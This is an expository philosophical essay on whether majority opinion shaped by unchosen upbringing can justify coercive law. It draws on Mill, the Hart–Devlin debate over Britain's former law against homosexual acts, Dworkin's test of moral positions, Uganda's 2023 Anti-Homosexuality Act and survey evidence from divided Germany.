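# Whether majority opinion can justify law when upbringing and environment formed it

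## The argument and the terms it uses

In a democracy, a law that a majority passes binds everyone, including the people who voted against it. Political philosophers have long asked what entitles the majority to force the minority, and one common answer is based on what the majority wants or believes. An old objection to this answer is that nobody chooses their parents, their school or the country they grow up in, yet these form much of what people want and believe. If a majority got its opinions that way, the objection goes, those opinions cannot justify forcing anybody to do anything.

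In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 40 fish on Sundays. The village votes 60 to 40 to forbid Sunday fishing, with fines for offenders and jail for those who refuse to pay. Each of the 60 would have voted the other way if they had grown up in a different household. The 40 can fairly ask why they should go to jail because of where their neighbours happened to grow up.

### What the words mean

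In this report, a law or a government is legitimate when it has moral permission to enforce its decisions by coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the American philosopher John Rawls took legitimacy to be about justifying coercive power, while Joseph Raz tied it to authority, the power to place people under a duty to obey. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its people believed in it. Weber's question about the village would be whether the 40 accept the vote. This report is about the moral question of whether anyone may jail them.

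A state may be permitted to coerce people without having the power to create duties for them. Philip Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy, the permission to coerce, as more basic than that power, and denies that it brings a duty to obey every law. He holds that citizens of a legitimate state owe it only to keep their opposition within the system. On this view, a fisherman may campaign against the ban, go to court, or even fish in open protest and accept the fine, but he may not try to overthrow the council. Rawls held that an institution can also be legitimate and still unjust, so the 40 cannot show that the ban is illegitimate merely by showing that it is a bad law.

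Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. Imprisonment is the usual model because it works however stubborn the prisoner is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that people sometimes extend the word to advertising, social pressure or upbringing, but sets that usage aside. Counting upbringing as coercion here would concede half of the objectors' case by definition, because it would mean that the parents of the 60 coerced them into the opinion they now use to coerce the 40.

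"Opinion" can also mean either a preference or a moral judgement. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, and it may concern only their own life (a quiet Sunday for me) or also how others live (no fishing on Sunday by anyone). A moral judgement is a belief that something is right or wrong, which can be supported by reasons and can be mistaken. The argument works differently against each, and we can't tell from a show of hands whether the 60 were expressing preferences or moral judgements.

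### The argument in steps

1. Those who coerce others owe them a justification.
2. For this law, the justification on offer is the majority's opinion.
3. Causes that the members of the majority did not choose produced that opinion.
4. An opinion with such causes justifies nothing.
5. So the coercion is unjustified.

The demand for a justification in step 1 has a weak and a strong reading. On the strong one, each person must actually accept the reasons for the law. Hardly any law would meet that standard, since people disagree about nearly everything that comes to a vote. Under Rawls's more modest principle, power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. The argument requires even less, only a reason good enough to justify the ban to the 40, whether or not they accept it. Philosophers also disagree about what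 needs justifying. James Boettcher (2017), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, argues that it is political decision-making about a society's basic institutions, and that the need arises partly because those institutions are coercive. On that account, the 40 should direct their complaint more at how the village makes its decisions than at the fine.

Step 2 limits the argument more than its defenders may notice, because the argument applies only where the opinion itself has to justify the law. Suppose the 60 point out that the lake is running out of fish and that a weekly day of rest would let the stock recover. The justification is then the state of the lake, and its strength depends on the evidence about fish, regardless of who taught the 60 to care. The argument is therefore strongest against legal moralism, the view that the state may forbid conduct because it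 is immoral, even if it harms nobody. This holds at least when the only proof offered of immorality is that most people feel it. Step 5 also claims slightly too much, since the ban is unjustified only so far as it rests on the opinion, and it may have other support.

Step 3 is a factual claim, and it is truer of some opinions than others. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it true of many religious and political beliefs. In his Gifford lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he pointed to how reliably children end up with their parents' views. He did not mean that these people lack reasons for their beliefs. A Catholic may have thought hard about her faith and kept it, but upbringing explains why she is a Catholic and her equally thoughtful neighbour is a Presbyterian.

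The argument depends mostly on step 4, the claim that an opinion with unchosen causes justifies nothing. Every opinion has causes, and nearly all of them trace back to something the holder did not choose. Someone who makes the argument has to explain why that disqualifies the opinion. There are at least three explanations, and they are easy to confuse because people express all of them in casual conversation as "you only think that because of how you grew up".

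### Three versions of step 4

On the control version, an opinion justifies nothing because its holder did not control how it formed. For example, one of the 60 is a woman whose parents kept Sunday strictly. She chose neither her parents nor the day, and she picked up her view of Sunday much as she picked up her accent. It seems unfair that other people should pay fines because of that view.

The control version would discredit too many beliefs. Cohen considered a man who grew up learning that the earth is round and who realises that, among flat-earthers, he would have learned that it is flat. Cohen thought this need not worry him, because his grounds for believing the earth is round are overwhelming. Yet the man had no more control over his geography lessons than the woman had over her Sundays, so if lack of control were enough, his belief would be worthless too. The control version also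 counts against the 40, whose love of fishing and conviction that it is harmless came from their childhoods. They stay ahead because of step 1, which requires a justification from people who want to use force but not from people who want to go fishing.

The debunking version is the narrower objection that the causes of the opinion had no connection with whether it is true. Cohen's main example is a pair of identical twins, separated at birth, who meet twenty years later. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each knows the other's arguments and can answer them, but then realises that, had they swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped faiths. Cohen argues that it is irrational to believe one thing rather than its rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than your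 rival's. Many people can see, when they reflect, that their grounds are no better and that upbringing made the difference. He concludes that their beliefs are irrational.

Cohen applied this to philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. He went to Oxford for graduate work in 1961, when he could have gone to Harvard, and came to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who trained at Harvard rejected it. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is not evidence for the distinction. He was not certain that his argument was sound, and Martijn Boot calls it fallacious in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

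*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) proposes a more careful test. It imagines a person who finds data on pet therapy for elderly patients convincing, then learns that the experimenters used subliminal cues to push half of the participants toward one reading of the data. Since there is a 50 per cent chance that she was among them, she ought to become less confident. She cannot reassure herself by saying that pet therapy obviously works and that she was lucky to see it. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. An unchosen cause of a belief matters only when it supplies such a reason, so the belief that the earth is round passes the test.

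The test for the 60 is therefore whether they have grounds, apart from their convictions about Sunday, to think their homes were better places to learn about Sunday than the homes of the 40. If both kinds of home look equally good, the 60 should be less sure of their view, but it doesn't follow that their view justifies nothing. Vavova is writing about what it is rational to believe, and a conclusion about law needs a further premise about how sure people must be before they may use force.

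Some philosophers apply the debunking version to morality as a whole. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* sets out Richard Joyce's argument that evolution can explain why humans have moral beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are true. Darwin remarked that if humans had evolved to live more like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. This argument is too strong for the 40 to use, because it would undermine both the belief that Sunday fishing is wrong and the first step of their own case, the belief that coercion needs a justification. One reply, made in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, is that if people sometimes hold a moral belief because they have recognised that it is true, then a purely causal history of the belief is incomplete, as it would be for competent beliefs in mathematics.

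On the independence version, an opinion justifies nothing because other people produced it by means that bypass reasoning. Hypnosis is the clearest example. Vavova mentions someone hypnotized into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine (it is Augusta), and uses the case to show that such a history is evidence of error. The independence version's objection is instead about whose opinion it is. Suppose a hypnotist made all 60 villagers believe that Sunday fishing is wicked. Even if they are right, something is wrong with the vote, because all 60 ballots reflect one person's will.

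Ordinary upbringing falls somewhere between hypnosis and reasoned discussion. Parents teach by habit, praise and example long before a child can weigh reasons. If all of that counts as bypassing reason, the independence version rules out nearly as much as the control version does. It also faces the reply that somebody has to form children's values, so some moral paternalism (interference intended to make a person morally better) is unavoidable.

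### What Mill concluded

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), came close to this argument twice. Both times he drew a more limited conclusion from it.

In the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill observed that most people's views about conduct are guided by a feeling that everybody should act as they would like them to. He wrote that such an opinion, without reasons behind it, is only one person's preference, and that if its sole support is that others feel the same, it is still only "many people's liking". He listed many causes of such likings, including prejudice, envy, self-interest and, above all, the interests of the dominant class. His examples of morality largely created by class interest included the relations between planters and slaves and between men and women. He complained that even reformers mostly asked what society ought to like, and seldom asked whether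 its likings should be a law to individuals.

From this he concluded that there must be a fixed limit on what opinion may enforce, and he proposed what is now known as the harm principle. Under it, society may use power over adults against their will only "to prevent harm to others". This rules out paternalism, which is interfering with people without their consent for their own good, whether physical or moral. Mill applied the limit to social pressure as well as to legal penalties. He exempted children, and he also exempted "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism acceptable if it improved them. He objected to likings that had no reasons behind them. An opinion with good reasons behind it is not mere liking, whatever its causes, so Mill's remark does not amount to step 4.

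Mill knew that the limit was open to attack, since nobody lives in isolation and a man who ruins himself usually hurts his family too. He answered that society may step in when someone does definite damage, or creates a definite risk of it, to another person or the public, or breaks a specific duty. He would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or policeman for being drunk on duty. By that standard, the village may make laws to protect its fish stocks but not to protect Sunday for its own sake.

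Mill makes the other remark in his chapter on free discussion. People who distrust their own judgement, he says, trust with perfect confidence in "the world", meaning their own party, church or class. It never troubles them that they came to trust that particular world by accident, or that the causes that made a man a Churchman (a member of the Church of England) in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. This is step 3 almost word for word, with a strong hint of the debunking version.

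But Mill inferred that people are fallible and therefore have no right to silence those who disagree. He considered the objection that governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. He answered that people may act on an opinion that has held up when everyone was free to attack it, but they may not forbid the attack, because that freedom is what entitles them to act. So for Mill a belief's bad origin does not discredit it for good, since discussion and experience can correct it. The 60 may not jail the 40 for arguing that Sunday fishing is innocent, and until they have heard that argument they have little right to trust their own view.

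He still did not oppose majority government. He would compel people to give evidence in court and to bear their share of the common defence. On duties to others, he thought the opinion of a majority, "though often wrong, is likely to be still oftener right", because its members are judging how conduct affects their own interests. When conduct concerns only the person doing it, he thought the majority was as likely to be wrong as right, because its opinion is then at best some people's view of what is good for other people.

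### What the argument threatens in majority rule

Defenders of majority rule usually justify it in one of three ways, and each version of the argument most strongly challenges a different one.

The simplest argument for majority rule is that it satisfies more preferences. If 60 people get the Sunday they want and 40 do not, that looks better than the reverse. A related argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* traces to Mill, is that sharing power forces decision-makers to take account of most people's interests. Its best-known modern support is Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The control version threatens the appeal to preferences. If a preference carries weight only when its holder had some control over how it formed, then 60 unchosen preferences weigh no more than 40.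 But preferences may not have to meet that condition, since thirst is unchosen too and seems to count. The debunking version has little force here, because a preference is neither true nor false. A separate doubt, unrelated to origins, is whether preferences about other people's lives should be counted at all. Mill thought them no more comparable to a person's feeling for his own opinion than a thief's desire to take a purse is to the owner's desire to keep it.

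Others defend majorities as more likely to be right, on the grounds that democratic decisions draw on many sources of information and broad discussion exposes bad ideas. The debunking version of the argument weakens this defense. Sixty votes against Sunday fishing may be little better evidence that it is wrong than one vote would be, if the same chapel taught all 60 voters as children. Mill's remedy was open discussion. How well it works among people who start with the same beliefs is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ from one subject to another.

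The remaining ground for majority rule is that a vote gives each person an equal say, which does not require the majority to be right. On some accounts a group has a right, within limits, to make bad decisions about its shared affairs, much as a person has about their own. The debunking version therefore does not weaken this ground, but the independence version does. If a hypnotist planted the opinion of the 60, each villager still cast one ballot, but the hypnotist in effect cast 60. Parents, churches and state schools also shape how people vote, so anyone who defends majority rule this way has to say whether any of them resembles the hypnotist closely enough to undermine that equality.

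## Britain's law against homosexual acts and the dispute over enforcing majority morality

The Sunday fishing ban is imaginary, but until 1967 England and Wales had a real law much like it. Sex between men was a crime, even between consenting adults in private, though sex between women was legal. Some men went to prison, and others paid blackmailers to keep quiet. In 1952 a court convicted Alan Turing, the mathematician who had helped break German codes during the Second World War, and two years later he killed himself.

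In 1954 the Home Office appointed a committee under Sir John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexual offences and prostitution. Lee, in *Radio, The Listener and The Times*, traces the decision to the prosecution of some prominent men and the risk of blackmail. The committee reported in September 1957 and recommended, by twelve votes to one, that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be a crime. It said the purpose of the criminal law was to keep public order and decency, protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and guard the young and vulnerable against exploitation. It said private morality and immorality outside those purposes were "not the law's business", but added that saying so did not condone private immorality.

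The government soon acted on the committee's advice about prostitution but took a decade to act on its advice about homosexual acts. The Sexual Offences Act 1967 then made sex between two men legal in England and Wales if both were at least 21 and they were in private, with exceptions for the armed forces and the merchant navy. Lee notes that successive archbishops of Canterbury, Geoffrey Fisher and Michael Ramsey, supported the liberalisation. Their church did not approve of homosexual acts, so a person could think them wrong without wanting the police involved. The number of people who think something immoral therefore doesn't show how many want it punished.

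### Devlin's lecture

The best-known objection to the report came from a judge, Patrick Devlin, who disputed the committee's reasoning in a lecture to the British Academy in March 1959. He had no enthusiasm for the existing law. In his evidence to the committee, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he said that where there was no danger of corruption, the law did no good that outweighed the misery of exposure and imprisonment. He could not remember ever sending anyone to prison in such a case. He nevertheless proposed keeping the most serious offence, as an illogical English compromise, but by 1964 he publicly supported decriminalisation.

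In *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin (1959) started from existing criminal law, under which a victim's consent is no defence to murder and a man who agrees to a beating has still been assaulted. Devlin argued that if the law existed only to protect individuals, they could waive its protection. Because they can't, he concluded that the law must also protect moral principles such as the sanctity of life. He listed other crimes that people can commit in private without harming anyone who hasn't consented, including suicide pacts, duelling and incest between brother and sister, and nobody had proposed legalising all of them.

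The law's morality historically came from Christianity, but Devlin accepted that a state which lets its citizens disbelieve Christian doctrine can't enforce Christian morals simply because they are Christian. He therefore looked for another source in the nature of society. A society, he said, is a community of ideas about how its members should behave, and it falls apart if they lose their basic agreement about good and evil. He argued that a society may use the law to defend its common morality, just as it may defend itself against treason, because it needs a common morality as much as it needs a government.

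Devlin concluded that the state's power to legislate against immorality has no theoretical limits. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but suppose a quarter or half of the population did the same. He thought it impossible to say in advance how many drunkards there must be before the law may intervene, so private drunkenness could not be permanently exempt from legislation.

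Devlin looked for a society's morality in the judgment of the "right-minded man", whom he also called the man in the jury box, rather than in a majority vote or the consent of every citizen. For the law's purposes, he held, something is immoral if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree that it is after discussing it. He did not require the right-minded man to have reasons, and accepted that he might judge mostly by how he felt. Devlin thought mere dislike was not enough, but he took deep and genuine disgust as a good sign that a practice was near the limits of toleration. If people who considered homosexuality calmly still found it so abominable that its mere presence was an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it.

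He cautioned that the law should allow as much freedom as is consistent with the integrity of society, respect privacy where it can, and demand only a minimum of good behaviour. He added that it should be slow to act on new moral questions, since the indignation behind a law may have faded by the next generation.

Devlin also answered, almost in passing, the complaint that the majority's opinions came from its upbringing. "It does not matter whence the community of thought comes," he wrote, adding that it need not even be right, provided that it is honest and dispassionate. His example was monogamy, which he said became part of English life because the English were Christians. He argued that it remains because it is part of the house they live in and removing it would bring the house down, so a non-Christian who wants to live there has to accept it too.

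This answer is better than it may look, because Devlin justifies the law by the survival of society, much as villagers might defend their fishing ban by pointing to the shortage of fish. He uses the feelings of the man in the jury box only to show which beliefs society depends on, so telling this man that he got his feelings from his parents doesn't weaken the argument. But Devlin now needs evidence that society really would be in danger, and his lecture contains hardly any. He says only that history shows a loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage of collapse.

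### Hart's replies

H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied in a BBC radio talk that July and later at greater length in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He had known Turing during the war, and Lee thinks this helps to explain his anger at the comparison of homosexuality to treason. Treason has a public aim and public consequences, and it is hard to see a corresponding aim in private sex between two men.

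Hart's main objection was that Devlin's claim about society was either unsupported or empty, as Bassham (2012) explains in *Legislating Morality*. If Devlin was predicting that societies collapse when they stop enforcing their morality, he needed evidence. Several European countries had legalised homosexual acts long before, despite strong public disapproval, and had not disintegrated. If he meant that a society is its shared morality, then any moral change replaces one society with another by definition. That would apply to abolishing slavery as much as to tolerating vice, so it gives nobody a reason to resist a particular change.

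In 1965 Devlin replied that he had never claimed that every breach of morality threatens society, any more than every subversive act does. He argued that both can threaten it, so neither can be permanently beyond the law. This reply answers some of the ridicule of his lecture, but it also makes his conclusion much weaker. Bassham points out that a bad enough outbreak of lice could in principle justify regulating hair length by law, but nobody would infer that the state may regulate haircuts now. Devlin needed to show that the danger was real. He never did, and Bassham judges that Hart won this part of the debate.

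Hart also doubted that every society is entitled to preserve itself, in a passage that Burra (2018) reprints in a course reader, *Selected Topics in Philosophy*. If a society were mainly devoted to persecuting a racial or religious minority, Hart wrote, its disintegration might be morally better than its survival. He distinguished "positive morality", the morality a group actually shares, from "critical morality", the general principles people use to judge institutions, including that shared morality. Whether the state may enforce positive morality is a question for critical morality. Finding out what most people believe can't answer it, just as the popularity of laws against relationships between black and white people did not show that those laws were justified.

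Hart objected to enforcing sexual morality in particular because of the suffering it causes. Most people are not tempted to steal or kill from day to day, so they can easily obey laws against theft and murder. But sexual desire recurs and matters to a person's whole emotional life, so a law that forbids someone ever to act on it can cause a special degree of misery. A lawmaker who considers only how strongly the majority feels leaves out this misery.

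Hart also saw a confusion about democracy behind Devlin's position. People can easily slide from believing that political power is best entrusted to the majority to believing that the majority has a moral right to dictate how everyone should live. Hart called the second belief "moral populism". Someone can accept majority government without holding that belief, and can criticise or resist what a majority does with its power. *Enforcing a Shared Morality* similarly concludes that Devlin's argument ultimately rests on a mistaken theory of democracy.

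The charge is a little unfair to the lecture, since Devlin said that a majority's dislike is not enough and asked for something closer to unanimity. But his jury of twelve is imaginary, and a real legislator who tried to apply the test would probably rely on polls, letters from constituents and his own sense of what people feel. That would bring back the majority opinion that Devlin had called insufficient. Devlin also argued that if citizens are equals, an Oxford professor's moral views should count for no more than those of a man on a bus. Hart's best answer is to agree, but to insist that jailing somebody requires good reasons, which a professor may also lack.

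Hart wanted legislators to examine the public's disgust rather than measure it. Lee quotes his questions from the radio talk: whether the general morality is "based on ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding", whether people falsely believe that those who break it are dangerous in other ways, and whether they understand the blackmail and misery that the law causes. These questions are about whether the beliefs people picked up where they grew up are accurate, not about where that was.

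### Ronald Dworkin's test for a moral position

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1966), in *Wolność a moralizm*, the Polish version of his article on Devlin, thought most critics had focused on the wrong argument. He agreed with Hart about the argument from social survival. In his reading, it first uses public outrage only to show that the law may consider a practice, then quietly treats that outrage as sufficient reason to punish it. Bassham thinks this misreads Devlin, who treated outrage as necessary for punishment but never sufficient. Dworkin was more interested in an argument about the majority's right to protect its surroundings, which he pieced together from Devlin's essays.

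One argument for enforcing majority morality is that if homosexuals lived freely, the social environment would change in ways nobody could fully predict. The family might lose its position as the normal institution around which people organise education, work and leisure. Everyone would feel the effects, much as wages and prices affect people who had no part in the bargaining. Those effects alone don't entitle the majority to jail anyone, but legislators have to decide whether protecting the threatened institution justifies restricting someone's liberty, and whether the practice that threatens it is immoral. According to this argument, legislators in a democracy should follow the community's moral consensus on whether the practice is immoral.

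Dworkin was willing to let the community's morality count, but he objected to Devlin's idea of what that morality is. When people say that something is immoral, they claim to hold a moral position, and others can ask for their reasons. Dworkin argued that, by ordinary standards, four kinds of reason fail to support such a position.

- Prejudice. A person who thinks others morally inferior because of their race, or some other characteristic they can't help having, is not making a moral judgement about anything they have done.
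- Bare emotion. "They make me sick" reports a reaction. Moral positions often come with strong feelings, but the position is supposed to justify the feeling, and a feeling with nothing behind it is closer to a phobia.
- False factual claims, when they are so implausible that the speaker would reject such poor evidence on any other subject. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* applies this to the claims that gay people were responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that they threaten the very existence of society.
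- Repetition. Someone who can say only that everybody knows it is wrong is passing on other people's beliefs.

A person who avoids all four must also be consistent. If he says homosexual acts are wrong because sex should be for having children, he should also object to contraception. He needn't be able to state his principle as a philosopher would, but he has to live and judge as though he held it.

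Suppose a town of 100 people votes 60 to 40 to keep the old law, and someone asks each of the 60 why.

| Reason given | Voters | Does it support a moral position? |
|---|---|---|
| "They aren't real men." | 8 | No, it is prejudice |
| "It turns my stomach." | 14 | No, it is bare emotion |
| "It ruins men's health." | 9 | No, it is a false factual claim |
| "Everyone knows it's wrong." | 12 | No, it is repetition |
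| "Sex belongs only in marriage." (They condemn adultery and unmarried couples as well.) | 17 | Yes |

Forty-three of the 60 fail the test, leaving 17. Their votes still count, so the result is still 60 to 40. But a legislator would be wrong to say that the town has judged these acts immoral, because only 17 people have made that judgement and the other 43 have expressed something else. Some of the 40 would probably fail the test too, since people can repeat "live and let live" as a slogan. That matters less, because they aren't asking the state to imprison anyone.

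The result depends on invented numbers. In a devout town, 55 of the 60 might give the answer about marriage and apply it strictly to themselves. Dworkin's test would then give no reason to deny that the town holds a moral position. Bassham argues that the test fails as a general reply to Devlin because it still permits morals laws that come from genuine conviction. He prefers an answer from Joel Feinberg and Andrew Altman, who say that some individual rights hold even against sincere and well-reasoned majorities. For example, a society may not restrict someone's religion merely because it feels that his worship might slightly change the moral atmosphere. Dworkin later objected to counting preferences about how other people live.

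### Causes or reasons

Dworkin's test depends mainly on the reasons a person can give for a moral view, rather than on how he came by them. He said that people need reasons of their own, but that others may have taught them those reasons. A woman whose parents taught her that sex belongs in marriage passes if she understands the view, can defend it and applies it fairly. Her neighbour fails if he can offer only disgust, even if he came to it entirely by himself. Their results differ although neither of them chose their starting point.

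So Dworkin's test gives no support to the control version of the argument against majorities, which would disqualify both. It gives some support to the complaint about mere liking, which goes back to Mill. It also leaves part of the debunking worry unanswered, because a person can pass the test and still have good grounds for being less certain than she is. Cohen's twins, the Catholic and the Presbyterian, could both pass easily, since each has reasons and applies them consistently.

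If someone can defend a view she was raised to hold, her unchosen upbringing is no reason to disregard what she says, but it is a reason to check whether her case would persuade somebody raised differently. A defence that persuades only people who already share its conclusion may be sincere and still be a poor basis for imprisoning a man who doesn't share it.

Dworkin's test also favours people who went to good schools, because they are better at giving reasons, including reasons for things they would have believed regardless. An articulate bigot may therefore pass the test when a kind neighbour who struggles to explain his views fails it. Devlin's standard at least avoids this bias, because his man in the jury box is not expected to reason. Dworkin's allowance for people who can't state their principles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to judge whether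 an unstated principle is there.

### The case for Devlin

For decades, most people who taught the subject thought Hart had won, but that has changed. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book with a special issue in 2013, and that well over half of its contributors thought Devlin had the better of the argument.

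Devlin had asked how the harm principle could explain laws that nearly everyone wanted to keep. Hart replied that drug laws and the rule that consent is no defence to assault are paternalism, since they protect people from themselves. He justified laws against cruelty to animals by the harm to animals, and laws against bigamy by the offence it gives to religious feelings. He said almost nothing about incest. Devlin found these replies puzzling. He asked why the law could protect a man from harming his body but not his character, and why it could spare religious people the offence of bigamy but not the offence of homosexuality. Bassham gives Devlin a slight edge here, which seems right, because Hart had accepted paternalism and offence as grounds for law and needed to say where they stop. Feinberg later made the serious attempt to do so, in four volumes.

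In *Devlin Was Right*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1999) defends Devlin's answer to Hart's question of whether immorality as such ought to be a crime. He denies that there is a principled line that lets the law consider harm but not immorality. For example, a surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone open, but the law punishes the mugger because he wrongs his victim, so even a law against harm relies on a judgement about what is wrong. A liberal who accepts this must explain why wrongness becomes irrelevant when there is no victim. One possible explanation is that a victim has a claim to protection, and in a victimless case nobody does. But that is a moral argument about what the state is for, and it can't be settled by saying that morality is none of the law's business.

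Bassham lists other defenders of legal moralism who appeal to different goods, including Robert George (flourishing relationships and a sound moral environment), John Finnis (human fulfilment) and Basil Mitchell (valuable institutions and traditions). He observes that they have largely abandoned Devlin's reliance on conventional morality and the threat of social collapse. They hold that the state may forbid what really is immoral, which is very different from what most people feel is immoral.

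This makes their position stronger against the argument from upbringing. If an act is wrong, it doesn't matter that the majority learned to say so in Sunday school, just as it doesn't matter who taught them that the earth is round. But they also give up the claim that majority opinion justifies the law. They now have to show those who disagree that the act is wrong, and they can't do that by citing how many people think so. On homosexuality, that is considerably harder than the task Devlin had set himself.

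### What happened to the majority

The National Centre for Social Research has asked people in Britain about same-sex relations since 1983 in its British Social Attitudes survey. That year, 50 per cent said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were always wrong, and 17 per cent said they were not wrong at all. Opinion hardened during the AIDS epidemic, and by 1987 the figures were 64 and 11 per cent. Opinion later softened, with 22 per cent saying "always wrong" and 47 per cent "not wrong at all" in 2012. By 2022 the share saying "not wrong at all" had reached 67 per cent.

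These numbers count against Devlin's factual claims. Twenty years after Parliament changed the law, nearly two thirds of the public still thought homosexual acts always wrong, yet the country had not disintegrated from tolerating them. Nor did it disintegrate when the disapproval later faded. Devlin accepted that the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next, but he supposed that moral standards do not. Yet answers to the survey's question about whether homosexual acts are wrong shifted by about fifty percentage points in 35 years. Bassham adds that Europe has become more secular and more liberal without large numbers of people abandoning the rest of their morality.

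Defenders of Devlin can answer that a society may decay in ways a survey about sex wouldn't detect, or that the decay will take longer. They may be right, and a prediction of collapse without a date is hard to refute, but it is also a weak reason to imprison people now.

The change in majority opinion alone can't show that the earlier majority was wrong. People who grew up in the 1990s didn't choose their surroundings any more than people who grew up in the 1930s did, so if upbringing discredits the 64 per cent, it discredits the 67 per cent too. Opinion may also swing back, and nobody who now thinks the old law unjust would accept that a new poll had made it just.

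The change shows how much the old consensus depended on its time. Anyone who defended the law in 1957 by saying that right-minded people could not think otherwise was mistaken, because within a few decades most of them did. If majority opinion itself justified the law, then it was right to prosecute Turing in 1952 and would be wrong to prosecute him now for the same acts. His posthumous royal pardon in 2013 would then look odd. It is natural to think that the prosecution was unjust even at the time, when the majority supported it.

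Why people changed their minds matters more than the fact that they did. If they met gay colleagues and relatives and discovered that their beliefs about them were false, then the later opinion has better support than the earlier one, for a reason Hart's questions would have identified in 1959. If they merely absorbed a new fashion from television, it has no better support. The survey figures can't separate these explanations, and no doubt each is true of some people.

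### Uganda

In other countries, the argument is still about whether to imprison people for homosexual acts. Uganda's parliament passed the Anti-Homosexuality Act in 2023 with almost no votes against it. The Act punishes same-sex acts with life imprisonment, permits the death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality", and sets a prison term of up to twenty years for "promotion" of homosexuality. A group including the member of parliament Fox Odoi-Oywelowo asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down.

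In April 2024 five Ugandan judges unanimously upheld most of the Act. They struck down a few provisions that they found incompatible with rights to health, privacy and freedom of religion, including a duty to report suspected homosexual acts and a ban on letting premises for them. They relied heavily on public morality to uphold the rest. Under Uganda's constitution, judges must exercise their power in conformity with the values, norms and aspirations of the people. The court treated the Act, which the people's elected representatives had passed by an overwhelming majority, as a reflection of those norms. It also cited the United States Supreme Court's 2022 abortion decision, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, to support weighing individual autonomy against a nation's history and traditions.

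In Hart's terms, the court used positive morality to answer a constitutional question, and the text of the constitution gave it some licence to do so. Judges have to apply the constitution they have, but that could show at most that the ruling was good law, not that anyone is morally permitted to jail people for life under the Act. The size of the parliamentary majority is no better evidence of moral permission in Kampala than it was in London. Dworkin's test would also require someone to find out how much of the popular norm rests on conviction and how much on disgust or rumour.

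Both sides in Uganda argue about where the opinion came from. Supporters of the Act often describe homosexuality as a Western import. Opponents reply that the prohibition was the import, since Britain introduced laws against sex "against the order of nature" when it ruled the country. The opponents are right about the criminal law, and the history is uncomfortable for Britain, which dropped its own prohibition in 1967 after leaving the one abroad in force. But this history doesn't settle much, because people may now hold a norm of colonial origin sincerely and thoughtfully, and a practice would be no more harmful for having come from abroad.

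The petitioners appealed to Uganda's Supreme Court. A year after the judgment, the court had not ruled, and the rest of the Act was still in force.

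## East and West Germany, where two states formed two publics

We can't know what Ugandans would think now if Britain had never ruled them, but Germany offers something closer to an experiment. From 1949 to 1990 it was divided into a communist state in the East and a capitalist state in the West, which then reunited under western institutions. The two states had treated their citizens very differently. In 1988 an East German with a university degree took home about 15 per cent more than a blue-collar worker, compared with 70 per cent more in the West. If surroundings form political opinions, East and West Germans should have disagreed once they began voting together, especially about what a government owes its citizens.

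### The gap in support for the state

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, measured this disagreement with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that returns to the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, needing care, and supporting a family. The five possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The economists counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state. They compared people who had lived in the East before reunification with people who had lived in the West, wherever they lived at the time of the survey. They had about 7,000 sets of answers from easterners and 11,400 from westerners.

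Easterners were poorer on average, and poorer people gain more from state support, so the economists controlled for income, as well as for age, education, occupation and family. Easterners in 1997 were still between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state, depending on the question. Also controlling for the public money that flowed from richer regions to poorer ones removed about a quarter of the gap, on average. The economists attributed the rest to the effect of life under communism on people's preferences. People's votes were consistent with their answers. In the 1998 federal election, the successor to East Germany's ruling party won about 20 per cent of the vote in the East and 1 or 2 per cent in the West.

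The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It ranged from 21 to 49 points among Germans born in 1930 or earlier, and from 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were children or young teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell.

Between 1997 and 2002 the overall gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that pace it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones growing up.

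That forecast now looks optimistic. When the panel's interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, easterners were still more likely to favour the state in all five situations. Those who had also answered in 1997 and 2002 had not, on average, moved significantly closer to western opinion since 2002. By then the survey included people born in the 1990s, who had never lived under communism. Among them, on two of the five questions, those with a parent from the East leaned more towards the state, whereas being born in an eastern region made no clear difference. The sample of young people was small, but the result suggests that they got these opinions at home.

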